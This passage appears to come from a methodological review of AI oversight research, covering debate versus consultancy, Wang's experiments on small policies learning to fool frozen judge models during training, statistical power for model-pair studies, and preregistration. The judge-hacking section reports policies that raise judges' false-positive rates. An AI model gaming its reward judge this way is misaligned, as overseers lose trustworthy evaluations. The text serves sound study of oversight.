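The critic-judge gap separates the pairs that benefited from those that didn't, and no pair has a gap between 1 and 12 points. The judge's solve rate doesn't separate them, because the judges with the highest and lowest solve rates both benefited. The debater's lead in solve rate doesn't separate them either.

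Elasky and colleagues say the generator-verifier gap doesn't predict which pairs benefit because it is positive for all five. That rules out a simple rule such as "debate helps whenever checking is easier than solving." But the gap is larger for every pair that benefited than for either pair that didn't, so a cutoff of 14 points would also separate the groups. The margin between the groups is less than 4 points, though, and two of the figures come from a test with only 120 puzzles. The critic-judge gap correlates more strongly with the size of the benefit, at about 0.9 compared with 0.7, but five pairs are too few to show that the correlations really differ.

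A property could plausibly separate three pairs from two by chance. There are ten ways to choose three pairs out of five. If a continuous property has nothing to do with debate, each set of three is equally likely to have the highest values, so the property picks out the right three with probability 1/10. If the researcher would also have accepted the right three having the lowest values, the probability is 1/5.

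Trying several properties makes a chance success more likely. With three independent candidates, the probability that at least one separates the groups in the predicted direction is

1 − (9/10)³ = 0.27

and in either direction it is 1 − (4/5)³, or 0.49. Raw judge ability, the generator-verifier gap and the critic-judge gap are three candidates, though they aren't independent, since the critic's skill at checking enters two of them. Overlap of this kind lowers the probability, while any further candidates that researchers tried would raise it.

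Unlike an irrelevant property, the critic-judge gap would show some association with debate's benefit even if the critic's skill didn't matter, because researchers calculate both by subtracting a score from the same judge on the same solutions. For the gap, they subtract the judge's score on bare solutions, and for debate's benefit, its score under consultancy. Anything that lowers both scores, such as an unsuitable prompt, increases both differences.

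The task may also explain why the method works for some pairs and not others, since only the larger Qwen pair benefited on code. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the critic-judge gap from broader differences in capability, and they call their explanation a hypothesis supported within their own experiments.

### Evidence from inside a pair

A better critic is useful only if the judge checks its claims, so Elasky and colleagues also examined how judges reached their correct verdicts. The three judges that benefited did their own checking in 78% to 100% of the reviewed transcripts, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% under consultancy but only 31% under debate, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% and 53%. When these two judges saw only the critic's opening speech, the rates were 16% for gpt-oss and 25% for Qwen.

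These drops are more informative than the split between groups, because the judge, the problems and the solutions stayed the same. But they rely on labels from a single reviewer, a Claude Opus model using a questionnaire, and no human checked those labels. The reviewer scored 51 to 89 transcripts in each code condition. A reviewer that is too strict or too lenient in every condition would still detect a fall from 82% to 31%. The 100% score for Claude Opus 4.5 under debate deserves more caution, because the reviewer and the judge are from the same model family.

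The drops also don't establish that checking is necessary. In both pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, so even a careful judge would have had little to gain. A pair with a skilled critic and a judge that only summarizes would test this half of the explanation, but the study has none. People also can't use the checking rate under debate to decide whether to try debate, because they would have to run the debates to measure it.

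The judge swap is better evidence for the critic-judge gap as the explanation. Giving the larger Qwen pair a stronger judge cut the gap from about 19 points to 5 and debate's benefit by about three-quarters. Simplifying the original judge's prompt cut the gap to about 11 points and the benefit by about half. The prompt change is useful evidence because it altered only how well the judge classified solutions, not its underlying ability.

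Both changes went in the predicted direction, but the shared subtraction would also push them that way. Both involve only one set of Qwen debaters and critics. The researchers tried swapping the judge for the smaller Qwen pair too, but didn't report the results because the replacement judge got stuck repeating itself so often.

### Judge ability or capability gap

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang designed an experiment to compare two explanations for how quickly and how far a policy learns to exploit its judge. One is the difference in ability between judge and policy, and the other is the judge's ability alone. In most studies the two explanations make the same prediction, because replacing a judge with a better one also changes the gap. Telling them apart requires pairs with similar gaps but judges of different ability, or pairs in which the weaker judge has the larger gap.

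Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems, using the verdicts of frozen judges as the reward. The 12 combinations of policy and judge, or cells, had two to four training runs each. Before training, Wang measured each judge's discrimination by its AUC, which is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The capability gap was

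log-odds(judge's AUC) − log-odds(policy's accuracy)

so a larger gap here means a larger advantage for the judge.

Judges accept some wrong answers even before training, so the fooled fraction measures only the increase. It is (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀), where FPR₀ is the share of wrong answers judges accept at the start and FPR is the share they accept later. It is 0 when nothing has changed and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. Wang recorded the onset and the plateau. The onset is the first training step at which the fraction reached 0.5 and stayed there for two successive measurements. The plateau is the average fraction over steps 101 to 150.

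Two contrasts, specified before any run with the 3-billion-parameter judge, set the accounts against each other. All the judges in them are Qwen2.5 models.

| Contrast | Policy | Judge | Gap in the judge's favor | Onset (steps) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

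In both comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage failed sooner. If the size of the gap determined how quickly judges fail, that judge would have lasted at least as long as the other. In the first comparison it failed 3.5 times sooner, though this ratio depends somewhat on the threshold, because 0.5 is just above the 7B judge's plateau. With a threshold of 0.3, the ratio is 2.6.

Small policies probably don't exploit judges faster in general, although the cell with the larger gap has the smaller policy in both contrasts. Across the other cells, the smaller policy reached onset at almost the same step as the larger one with the 1.5B judge, earlier with the 3B judge, and later with the 7B judge. Changing the judge made a much larger difference. The 0.5B policy reached onset at step 19 with the 1.5B judge and at an estimated step 192 with the 7B judge, where three of the four runs ended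 before onset.

These contrasts are good evidence against the gap account for these particular models. Wang specified them as descriptive comparisons rather than formal tests, and had already run one cell of each.

Across all 12 cells, the plateau's rank correlation with the judge's AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies fooled more discriminating judges less deeply. Its correlation with the capability gap was −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34). Comparing the two explanations requires the difference between these correlations, which was −0.38 (−0.95 to 0.00). The fact that only one of the separate intervals excludes zero doesn't show that the judge's ability matters and the gap doesn't. Wang therefore says that 12 cells can't formally separate the two explanations, and notes that even these intervals are optimistic because the cells share models.

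More judges alone wouldn't have solved the problem. For a given policy, the gap is the judge's log-odds minus a constant, so the gap and the log-odds rank the judges identically. The plateau's rank correlation with either measure is −0.89 among the seven cells with the 0.5B policy and −0.70 among the five with the 1.5B policy. The accounts differ only in comparisons between policies, and the experiment has only two policies. Adding policies with a wide range of abilities would give the comparison far more power than adding ten more judges.

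### A blind test on three new judges

Wang also tried to predict the plateau from measurements made before training. Wang used the first eight cells for exploration, comparing eight candidate predictors with three simpler baselines, including AUC. The best predictor was a calibration slope, which mostly reflects how widely a judge's raw scores are spread. Its rank correlation with the plateau was 0.95 in absolute value, compared with 0.76 for AUC. But that high correlation is probably partly luck, because the slope was the best of eight candidates on only eight cells, and those cells contained only four judges.

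To check, Wang saved the predictor and its fitted formula in a locked file and recorded the file's digital fingerprint so that any later change could be detected. Wang then ran three judges that had not been used in the selection: Llama-3.1-8B and two OLMo-2 models. A fourth judge failed a minimum AUC requirement and was excluded from training. The three plateaus were 0.67, 0.85 and 0.99, and AUC ranked the judges correctly. The calibration slope got one comparison wrong, and its average error was 0.188, about twice AUC's 0.095.

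The locked predictor did not beat the baseline, but the test did not settle which is better. Three judges can be ranked in only six ways, so a random predictor gets the order exactly right one time in six. With five held-out judges, the chance would be 1 in 120. All three judges also faced the same 0.5B policy, so the test could not show whether the gap or the judge's ability explains when the method works. The written protocol had no rule for passing, so Wang had to borrow one from the exploratory stage after the runs finished.

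### Working rules for moderators

Before they see any results, researchers should name one or two candidate moderators, predict the direction of each one's effect, and choose a single way to measure it. "Capability gap" can mean a difference in parameter count, solve rate, leaderboard score or classification accuracy, and each extra measure they try makes it more likely that one will seem to explain the results by chance. They should report every candidate they tried, including those that failed.

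Researchers should also vary one model in the pair while holding the other constant. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), each of 15 models checked solutions by all 15. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The checker was the same, so its ability can't explain the drop. However, these figures measure the checker's accuracy, not the effect of an oversight method.

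To separate the gap from absolute ability, one can enter the two abilities as separate terms:

effect = α + β₁ × (overseer's ability) + β₂ × (overseen model's ability)

If only the gap matters, β₁ and β₂ are equal in size and opposite in sign. If only the overseer matters, β₂ is zero. The gap can't be added as a third term because it is the difference between the other two. Engels and colleagues give a reason to expect that the gap alone won't be enough to predict success. They modeled nested oversight, in which weak models oversee stronger ones that oversee still stronger ones. For a system 400 Elo points above its first overseer, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% with debate and between 9% and 14% in three other games. With the same 400-point gap, the rates were even lower for stronger systems.

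The evidence for a moderator should also hold when any one model family is removed. The table shows Wang's correlation between plateau and AUC, recalculated from the published cell averages with one family of judges removed at a time.

| Judges removed | Cells left | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | −0.69 |
| Llama | 9 | −0.80 |
| OLMo-2 | 10 | −0.75 |
| Qwen3 | 11 | −0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 | 6 | −0.31 |

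Most of the association comes from the Qwen2.5 judges, which are from the same family as both policies. Six cells are too few to show that it disappears for other judges, but there is one clear exception. With the 1.5B policy, the Qwen3 judge and a Llama judge had almost the same AUC (0.70) but plateaus of 0.98 and 0.80. Removing a family is a weak check when few families are present. Wang's calibration slope passed a test that left out Llama, but that test included only Qwen2.5 judges, and the slope then misranked a Llama judge and an OLMo judge. In the five-pair debate study, removing the Qwen models leaves two ARC pairs that benefited and one code pair that didn't, so the task explains the split as well as the critic-judge gap does.

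A moderator can have opposite effects in same-family and cross-family pairs. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models as checkers of each other's solutions. Models that were better at solving problems approved more incorrect solutions from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. A study that used only same-family pairs, as Elasky and colleagues did, could find a relationship that reverses when the judge and debater come from different developers.

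Finally, a moderator claim should cover only the range that was tested. All but one of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy. The exception had 0.6 billion parameters to the policy's 1.5 billion, but it was almost as good at the task, solving 58.5% of the problems to the policy's 61%. So the experiment doesn't show whether the gap matters when the policy is far more capable than its judge, which is the case Kenton and colleagues were worried about. A straight line fitted to small gaps is a poor guide to large ones, because these relationships aren't always linear. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable checkers were steadily more accurate on problems of medium difficulty, but that accuracy leveled off at about 65% on the hardest mathematics problems.

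## How many pairs a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment gives a significant result when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To calculate power, they have to assume an effect size, and the best choice is the smallest effect that would change what somebody does. Debate uses more model calls than consultancy, so a developer might adopt it for a gain of 5 points but not 1. In a tutorial for beginners, Charles notes that even researchers who report a power analysis often don't justify the effect size they assumed.

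Power calculations in oversight papers tend to use the number of items as the sample size. For the two pairs that debate didn't help, Elasky and colleagues calculated that nearly 1,000 programming problems gave them an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.3 points for the gpt-oss pair and 4.6 points for the smaller Qwen pair. Those figures are correct for those two pairs, but the smallest average effect across similar pairs that a study of five pairs can detect with the same reliability is about 13 points.

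*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) studies six models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its main test pooled 1,200 observations per condition and had statistical power above 99%. The paper estimates that detecting a true correlation of 0.5 across models would take about 29 models, and it recommends that future studies test at least 15 to 20.

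### Items or pairs

Suppose researchers test P separate pairs, with no models in common, on N items each. One measured effect has variance τ² + s²/N, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, and averaging P independent ones divides this by P:

variance of the average = τ²/P + s²/(PN)

N appears only in s²/(PN). As researchers add items, the variance falls toward τ²/P but never below it.

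For the five debate results, the random-effects estimate of τ was 7.0 points. The larger Qwen pair had a standard error of 1.86 with 976 problems, so s is 1.86 × √976, or 58. (The standard error of macro-F1 shrinks with the number of items in nearly the same way as that of an average.) The table uses these values, and its last column gives the chance of detecting a true average effect of 5 points with a t test.

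| Design | Items in total | Standard error of the average | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pairs, 976 items each | 4,880 | 3.2 | 22% |
| 5 pairs, 9,760 items each | 48,800 | 3.1 | 23% |
| 10 pairs, 488 items each | 4,880 | 2.4 | 47% |

Ten times as many items makes almost no difference, while spreading the original number over twice as many pairs doubles the power.

If items were the only expense, researchers should test as many pairs as they could find. In practice each new pair has its own cost, such as adapting prompts and checking output formats. If adding a pair costs as much as running R items, the number of items per pair that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget is

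N = (s/τ) × √R

With the values above, this is about 260 items per pair if R is 1,000 and about 80 if R is 100. Estimates of item noise are unreliable with as few as 80 items, so a minimum of a few hundred is sensible.

Items sometimes matter as much as pairs. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* compares adding participants with adding trials in psychology experiments. It finds that adding participants increases power more, but that researchers can trade one for the other with little loss of power when trial-to-trial variability is the limiting factor. In the debate example, item noise for one pair equals τ when the pair has s²/τ² items, or about 69. A study with 20 items per pair would gain nearly as much from doubling its items as from doubling its pairs.

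The same logic applies to training runs as to items. One run on each of twelve pairs gives a better estimate of the average than three runs on each of four, though researchers still need repeated runs to interpret any single pair.

The formula also leaves out the noise that pairs share when they all answer the same items. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) show in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, a review of designs in psychology, that giving each participant a different set of stimuli always yields more power than giving everyone the same set. Researchers with a large item pool can draw a new sample for each pair. But a difference between two pairs will then partly reflect the different items they answered.

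### Pairs needed for 80% power

The power of a t test on pair effects depends on the number of pairs and on the true average effect divided by the total standard deviation across pairs, √(τ² + s²/N). The five measured debate lifts had a standard deviation of 7.7. The table gives the number of separate pairs needed for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. These numbers were calculated from the noncentral t distribution, which describes the t statistic when the true effect isn't zero.

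| True average effect | Standard deviation of 5 | Standard deviation of 7.7 | Standard deviation of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 24 | 54 | 128 |
| 5 points | 10 | 21 | 48 |
| 9 points | 5 | 8 | 16 |

If the standard deviation is 7.7 points, an exact calculation gives a study about 81% power to detect a 5-point effect with 21 pairs, or a 9-point effect with 8 pairs. With 5 pairs, the power is about 20% for the 5-point effect and 51% for the 9-point effect.

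The second figure is not an assessment of the study by Elasky and colleagues, even though they observed an average lift of 9.0. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) advise against calculating a finished study's power from the effect it found, because the observed effect is a noisy estimate.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. If debate's true average benefit were 5 points and many laboratories each tested five pairs, about one in five would get a significant result. Their estimates would average nearly 9 points, because a laboratory would reach significance only if its estimate was too high or its pairs happened to agree unusually well. Readers who saw only the significant results would think debate was almost twice as useful as it is.

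Card and colleagues found this problem throughout language-processing research in 2020. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, a typical comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 points or more, but papers claimed an average improvement of 0.6 points. The most common design for studies with human raters had three raters for each of 100 items, which could detect only large differences. Their benchmarks are obsolete, but their warning about raters also applies to the judges in studies of model pairs. Raters differ in how they respond to a change in quality, so a power calculation that treats them as identical can overestimate power.

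Twenty-one separate pairs require 42 models, which is a lot. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures bias in how models respond to requests that would shift power, tested 22 single models and ran its t tests across them. Those models would make eleven separate pairs, enough to detect an average effect of about 7 points. But training 21 pairs with two methods and three seeds would take 126 runs, which would cost $31,500 at the $250 per run that one debate project estimated.

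### Power that stops rising

Psychologists studied the problem of a small second sample before AI researchers did. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments...*, showed that when participants and stimuli are both random, adding participants typically raises power only toward a "maximum attainable" value below 100%. This value can be low if there are few stimuli.

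Judd and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which participants respond to targets, such as photographs of faces, and each target appears in only one of two conditions. The effect is medium-sized, and the targets account for 30% of the variance. These settings imply that power can't exceed about 19% with eight targets, however many people take part. With 32 targets, the limit is about 70%. In an oversight study, the items correspond to the participants and the pairs to the targets. If τ is 7 points and the true average effect is 5, the limit for five pairs is 23%, and the first design in the table above almost reaches it.

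A recent study of model judges found a similar limit. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analyzed 350,000 scores that nine judges gave to the outputs of dozens of AI systems. Anand calculated reliability, the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems rather than from measurement error. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability is at most

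σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

where σ²(system × judge) measures how much judges differ in which systems they favor. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, this limit was 0.60, below the conventional target of 0.8. More items can't raise it, because a judge's fondness for a particular system affects every item.

Anand also found that leaving out three judges, including a deliberately weak one, raised the limit to 0.80, so the number of judges a study needs depends on which judges its claim covers. When judges compared two answers directly instead of scoring each alone, their disagreement about systems nearly disappeared and the limit rose to 0.99, although they then favored whichever answer came first. Changing the procedure can therefore reduce the variation that would otherwise require a larger sample. An oversight researcher might similarly reduce τ by finding a prompt that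 works for every judge, but the conclusion would then apply only to that prompt.

### Comparing layouts

When pairs share models, the variance of the average depends on how many different models fill each role, as the formula for crossed designs shows. Suppose the method's effect has a standard deviation of 5 points across overseers, 4 across overseen models and 3 across combinations of the two, which makes τ about 7.1. The table uses these values and leaves out item noise.

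| Layout | Models | Pairs run | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight overseers with one overseen model | 9 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Eight overseers with two overseen models | 10 | 16 | 3.4 |
| Three-by-three grid | 6 | 9 | 3.8 |
| Three separate pairs | 6 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Nine separate pairs | 18 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Four-by-four grid | 8 | 16 | 3.3 |
| Four two-by-two grids, all with different models | 16 | 16 | 2.4 |

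For eight overseers with one overseen model, the variance is 25/8 + 16 + 9/8 = 20.25, and most of it comes from the single overseen model. Doubling the overseers to 16 would lower the standard error only from 4.5 to 4.3, but running the original eight with a second overseen model would lower it to 3.4. This agrees with a rule of thumb from Judd and colleagues that researchers should enlarge the smaller of two samples when their sizes differ greatly and their variances are similar.

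Nine separate pairs estimate the average much better than a three-by-three grid with the same number of runs. The difference in power is larger than you would expect from the standard errors, because the grid estimates the variation from only three models in each role. If the true average were 9 points, a study with nine separate pairs would detect it about 92% of the time and one with the grid roughly 40%, using the Satterthwaite correction.

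When each model appears in only one pair, researchers can't tell how much of the variation in results comes from the overseers and how much from the models they oversee. This matters to a developer who can replace the overseer but not the model it oversees. Researchers can separate the two sources by testing every overseer with every overseen model in a grid, though three overseers give a very rough estimate of how much overseers vary. Separate pairs also require the most models for a given number of pairs. With only six models, a researcher can test three separate pairs or a full three-by-three grid, and the grid gives a slightly better estimate even of the average result.

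The four small grids are a compromise that Judd and colleagues call a replication design. Within each grid, researchers can compare two judges on the same two debaters, and because every grid uses new models, the average is about as precise as with nine separate pairs. The design takes 16 runs instead of nine, so it suits studies that can find models easily and have little training money to save, such as those that only run existing models.

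### Simulating a study before running it

The formulas above cover simple cases. For anything else, Card and colleagues recommend simulation, in which researchers generate artificial results from their assumptions and count how often the planned analysis detects the effect. For model pairs, the steps are:

1. Choose the layout, the smallest average effect worth detecting, and values for the spread across overseers, overseen models and combinations.
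2. Draw a random departure for each overseer, each overseen model and each combination. Add them to the average to get a true effect for every pair.
3. Add item noise, and noise between training runs if the method involves training.
4. Analyze the artificial results exactly as planned for the real ones, including any small-sample correction and the procedure for a spread estimated as zero.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of repetitions with a significant effect in the right direction.
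6. Set the average effect to zero and run everything again. If far more than 5% of the repetitions are significant, the analysis is wrong for this design.
7. Repeat with smaller and larger values of the spread.

For separate pairs, the whole simulation takes a few lines of R:

```
power <- function(P, N, average, tau, s, reps = 10000) {
  hits <- replicate(reps, {
    true_effect <- rnorm(P, average, tau)
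    measured <- rnorm(P, true_effect, s / sqrt(N))
    t.test(measured)$p.value < 0.05 && mean(measured) > 0
  })
  mean(hits)
}
power(P = 21, N = 976, average = 5, tau = 7.47, s = 58)
```

A τ of 7.47 with this item noise gives the total standard deviation of 7.7 used earlier, so the answer should be about 0.81. Running 10,000 repetitions estimates it to within about 0.01.

Step 6 can reveal mistakes that are easy to overlook. Many researchers would bootstrap the pairs, but with only five pairs, a 95% bootstrap interval for the average misses the true value about 15% of the time instead of 5%. Arawjo (2026) warns against bootstrap intervals in small evaluations for similar reasons in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations.

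Judd and colleagues also offer a web calculator for crossed designs. It takes each source of variation as a share of the total variance, and *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* shows how to convert variance estimates into these shares, using data from a reaction-time experiment.

### Where an estimate of τ can come from

Every calculation so far needs a value for τ, which researchers don't know before they start. Psychologists who use generalizability theory, the study of how far scores carry over to other raters and conditions, solve this by estimating each source of variation in one study and using the estimates to plan the next. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this to model-based scoring, where items, prompt variants and repeated runs all use model calls, so researchers can trade one for another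 within a budget. Models can be included as another source of variation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate language learners' responses, treats them as random when the conclusion is about models in general.

Published oversight studies can provide a first estimate of the standard deviation. It is 7.7 points across the five debate lifts, 9.7 across the eight judges in the study with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater, and 10.2 across the four combinations in the disagreement-resolution study. These studies used different methods and baselines, two of them reused the same models across pairs, and all three figures include measurement noise, but 10 points still seems a more prudent assumption than 7. With a standard deviation of 10, detecting a 5-point average takes 34 pairs.

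Medical researchers have used past meta-analyses to estimate typical values of τ. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) extends this approach to differences between groups of patients. Oversight research has too few multi-pair studies to do the same, but researchers could start collecting the data if studies published the effect and standard error for every pair.

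Researchers without relevant data can estimate τ from the share of pairs they think the method would harm. If effects follow a normal distribution, someone who expects an average benefit of 5 points and harm in about one pair in ten is assuming a τ of 5/1.28, or 3.9. If that person would not be surprised to see harm in a quarter of pairs, τ is 7.4.

A pilot usually estimates item noise well but τ poorly. With five pairs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which for the debate lifts is 4.6 to 22 points. Detecting a 5-point average would require 9 pairs at the lower limit and about 155 at the upper one. Estimates of item noise can also be wrong. In Anand's study, the service that ran the models initially returned a stored copy of the earlier answer for 99.8% of repeated requests, so the judges seemed perfectly consistent.

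Running 21 pairs based on the estimate of 7.7 is therefore risky, because the power would be 44% instead of 81% if the true standard deviation were 12. A more cautious planner could use the upper limit of a one-sided 80% interval, which is 12 here, and run 48 pairs. The range of plausible standard deviations narrows slowly as pairs are added, and with 20 pairs it still runs from 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate.

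### When only two or three pairs are affordable

With a standard deviation of 7.7 points, a t interval extends 19 points to either side of the average for three pairs and 69 points for two. A study with so few pairs cannot precisely estimate the average across models, whatever items or software it uses, but its results can still be useful.

Seven laboratories that each run three new pairs can pool their results to reach the 21 pairs that a 5-point effect requires. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers who repeat a psychology experiment should use new stimuli, and often more of them, so that the result doesn't depend on peculiarities of the original set. For the same reason, a second laboratory should mostly choose new models instead of retesting the first laboratory's pair.

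Pooling works best when the laboratories agree on the baseline, the scoring and the prompts. Judd and colleagues point out that when participants and stimuli come to a study in existing groups, the groups are often a random factor themselves, so power also depends on the number of groups. Suppose each laboratory writes its own prompts, and this adds a standard deviation of 4 points between laboratories. The standard error for seven laboratories with three pairs each rises from 1.7 to 2.3, and the power for a 5-point effect falls from 81% to about 46%. Using the same prompts everywhere avoids this loss but limits the conclusion to those prompts. If every laboratory also ran one pair in common, the differences on that pair would show how much their procedures affect the results. The laboratories also need to commit, before seeing their results, to sharing them, or the pool will contain too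 many successes.

A single laboratory can instead add pairs as money and new models become available. But if it tests for significance after each addition and stops when the result is favorable, it raises its chance of a false positive. *PowerGraph* (2022) lists rerunning an analysis after adding subjects among questionable research practices. Testing at the 5% level after five pairs and again after ten gives a false positive rate of roughly 8%, and five evenly spaced tests give about 14%. Researchers can keep the overall rate to 5% or less by fixing the number of tests beforehand and dividing the 5% between them. With two tests at 2.5% each, the multiplier on the standard error for the first five pairs rises from 2.78 to 3.50, so only a large and consistent effect would justify stopping early.

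The least demanding option is to make a narrower claim, about only the pairs tested. With two pairs, researchers can treat the models as fixed and spend the whole budget on items and repeated runs. Ordinary item-level power calculations are then correct. Elasky and colleagues' power calculation for the two pairs that debate didn't help is useful for this kind of claim, and someone who later tests a third pair can combine the new result with theirs.

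## Preregistering the analysis and the models to be tested

To preregister a study, researchers publish its hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data. Psychologists took up the practice after a project in 2015 repeated many published experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats found one. Part of the cause was p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result and then reporting only that one. Researchers can do this without noticing, because each choice looks sensible when they make it.

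Researchers running an oversight study decide which pairs to test, which model plays which role, how to word the prompts, what baseline to subtract, how to score the judge, what to exclude, which moderators to examine and when to stop adding pairs. These choices can change the result. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, a simpler judge prompt nearly halved debate's benefit for one pair.

### A catalog of choices

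*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices, in seven groups, that researchers can adjust when AI systems are the subjects of an experiment. The table gives some of Vaccaro's examples for each group and adds what each might look like in a study of debate.

| Group | Examples from the catalog | In a study of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Family, version, temperature, token budget | Replacing a judge after a poor pilot |
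| Tools and surroundings | Memory, tools, number of agents | Letting the critic run code but not the consultant |
| Prompts | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions | Rewriting the judge's instructions until debate wins |
| Design | Tasks, items, number of samples | Keeping only the task on which debate helps |
| Handling of responses | Parsing, refusals, retries | Retrying unreadable verdicts in one format only |
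| Analysis | Outcome, statistical test, exclusions | Choosing between accuracy and macro-F1 afterward |
| Reporting | Omitted models, undisclosed pilots | Leaving out pairs that debate harmed |

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull a later estimate toward it. The experiment crossed nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. Scores across the versions ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families that happened to agree and present their agreement as evidence that the finding is robust.

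Researchers can select model pairs in the same way. If debate were equally likely to help or harm each pair, a researcher who tried six unrelated pairs would have a 66% chance of finding at least three that improved. If the researcher had named three pairs in advance, the chance that all three improved would be only 12.5%.

Vaccaro's registration template requires researchers to name every model beforehand and report on all of them. They must also give exact model versions, access dates and the full text of every prompt, including the prompt for any model that scores answers. They must say how they will treat refusals, which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory, and how many prompts and models they tried during development. Plans may depend on early results if the registration already states the rule, for example that researchers will switch to harder items when accuracy exceeds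 90%. Researchers must also confirm that data collection has not begun.

### When the model already exists

Nobody can easily check whether researchers queried a model before registering their analysis. A psychologist can't see participants' answers before recruiting them, but anyone can query a released model, find a prompt that gives the desired result, and then register that prompt. The p-value would be meaningless even though the registration was accurately dated.

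Some registrations have no independent date. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses "pre-registered" for predictions saved in the project's own repository with a hash, a digital fingerprint of the file. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges that only a private repository records when its plan was frozen. Readers can use a hash to check that a file is the one the researchers hashed, but not when they wrote it. Public registries such as OSF and AsPredicted supply the date, though they can't show what the researchers ran beforehand.

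Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose testing on a model that doesn't exist yet:

1. Develop the prompts and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a developer releases an eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on the first one.

The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of unusable outputs, so that researchers don't have to accept a poor model just because it came next. The registration should also cover what happens if a new family appears.

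A developer's staff can query a model before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI ran candidate models on earlier ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often they would misbehave. Anyone with such access could tune a study to an unreleased model, so registrants should state that nobody on the team has that access.

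### Testing the protocol where nothing is true

Thomas and colleagues tried their protocol on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model labels each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The researchers assume people wrote them all, because the reviews predate widely available chatbots. In the other, a model reads a person's food diary for two consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories. There was no intervention between the days, and in the full dataset the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

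The researchers wrote 11 configurations, which differed in wording, worked examples, sampling settings and whether the model received items one at a time or in batches of ten. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day for at least 53% of the diaries. They tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and checked whether each hack still worked on the next model released.

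| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

They also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, failed on Grok 4.20.

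These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a configuration that had failed on one model worked on the next, which can be calculated from the published results. For the diaries, hacks worked again in 12 of 44 cases (27%), while configurations that had just failed worked on the next model in 31 of 129 (24%), so past success predicted almost nothing. The low threshold is a likely reason, since coin flips would favor the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Many of the 44 hacks may have been luck, which doesn't carry over to the next model. For the reviews, the figures were 6 of 23 (26%) and 16 of 163 (10%), so some of those configurations probably pushed several models in the same direction.

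Committing in advance helps in both cases because it prevents researchers from searching the new model's results for a success. Grok 4.20 crossed a threshold in five of the 22 combinations of task and configuration, and four of those five had not worked on GPT-5.4. Someone who waited for Grok 4.20 without preregistering could have searched all 22 combinations and reported one of the five.

### What one future model can't settle

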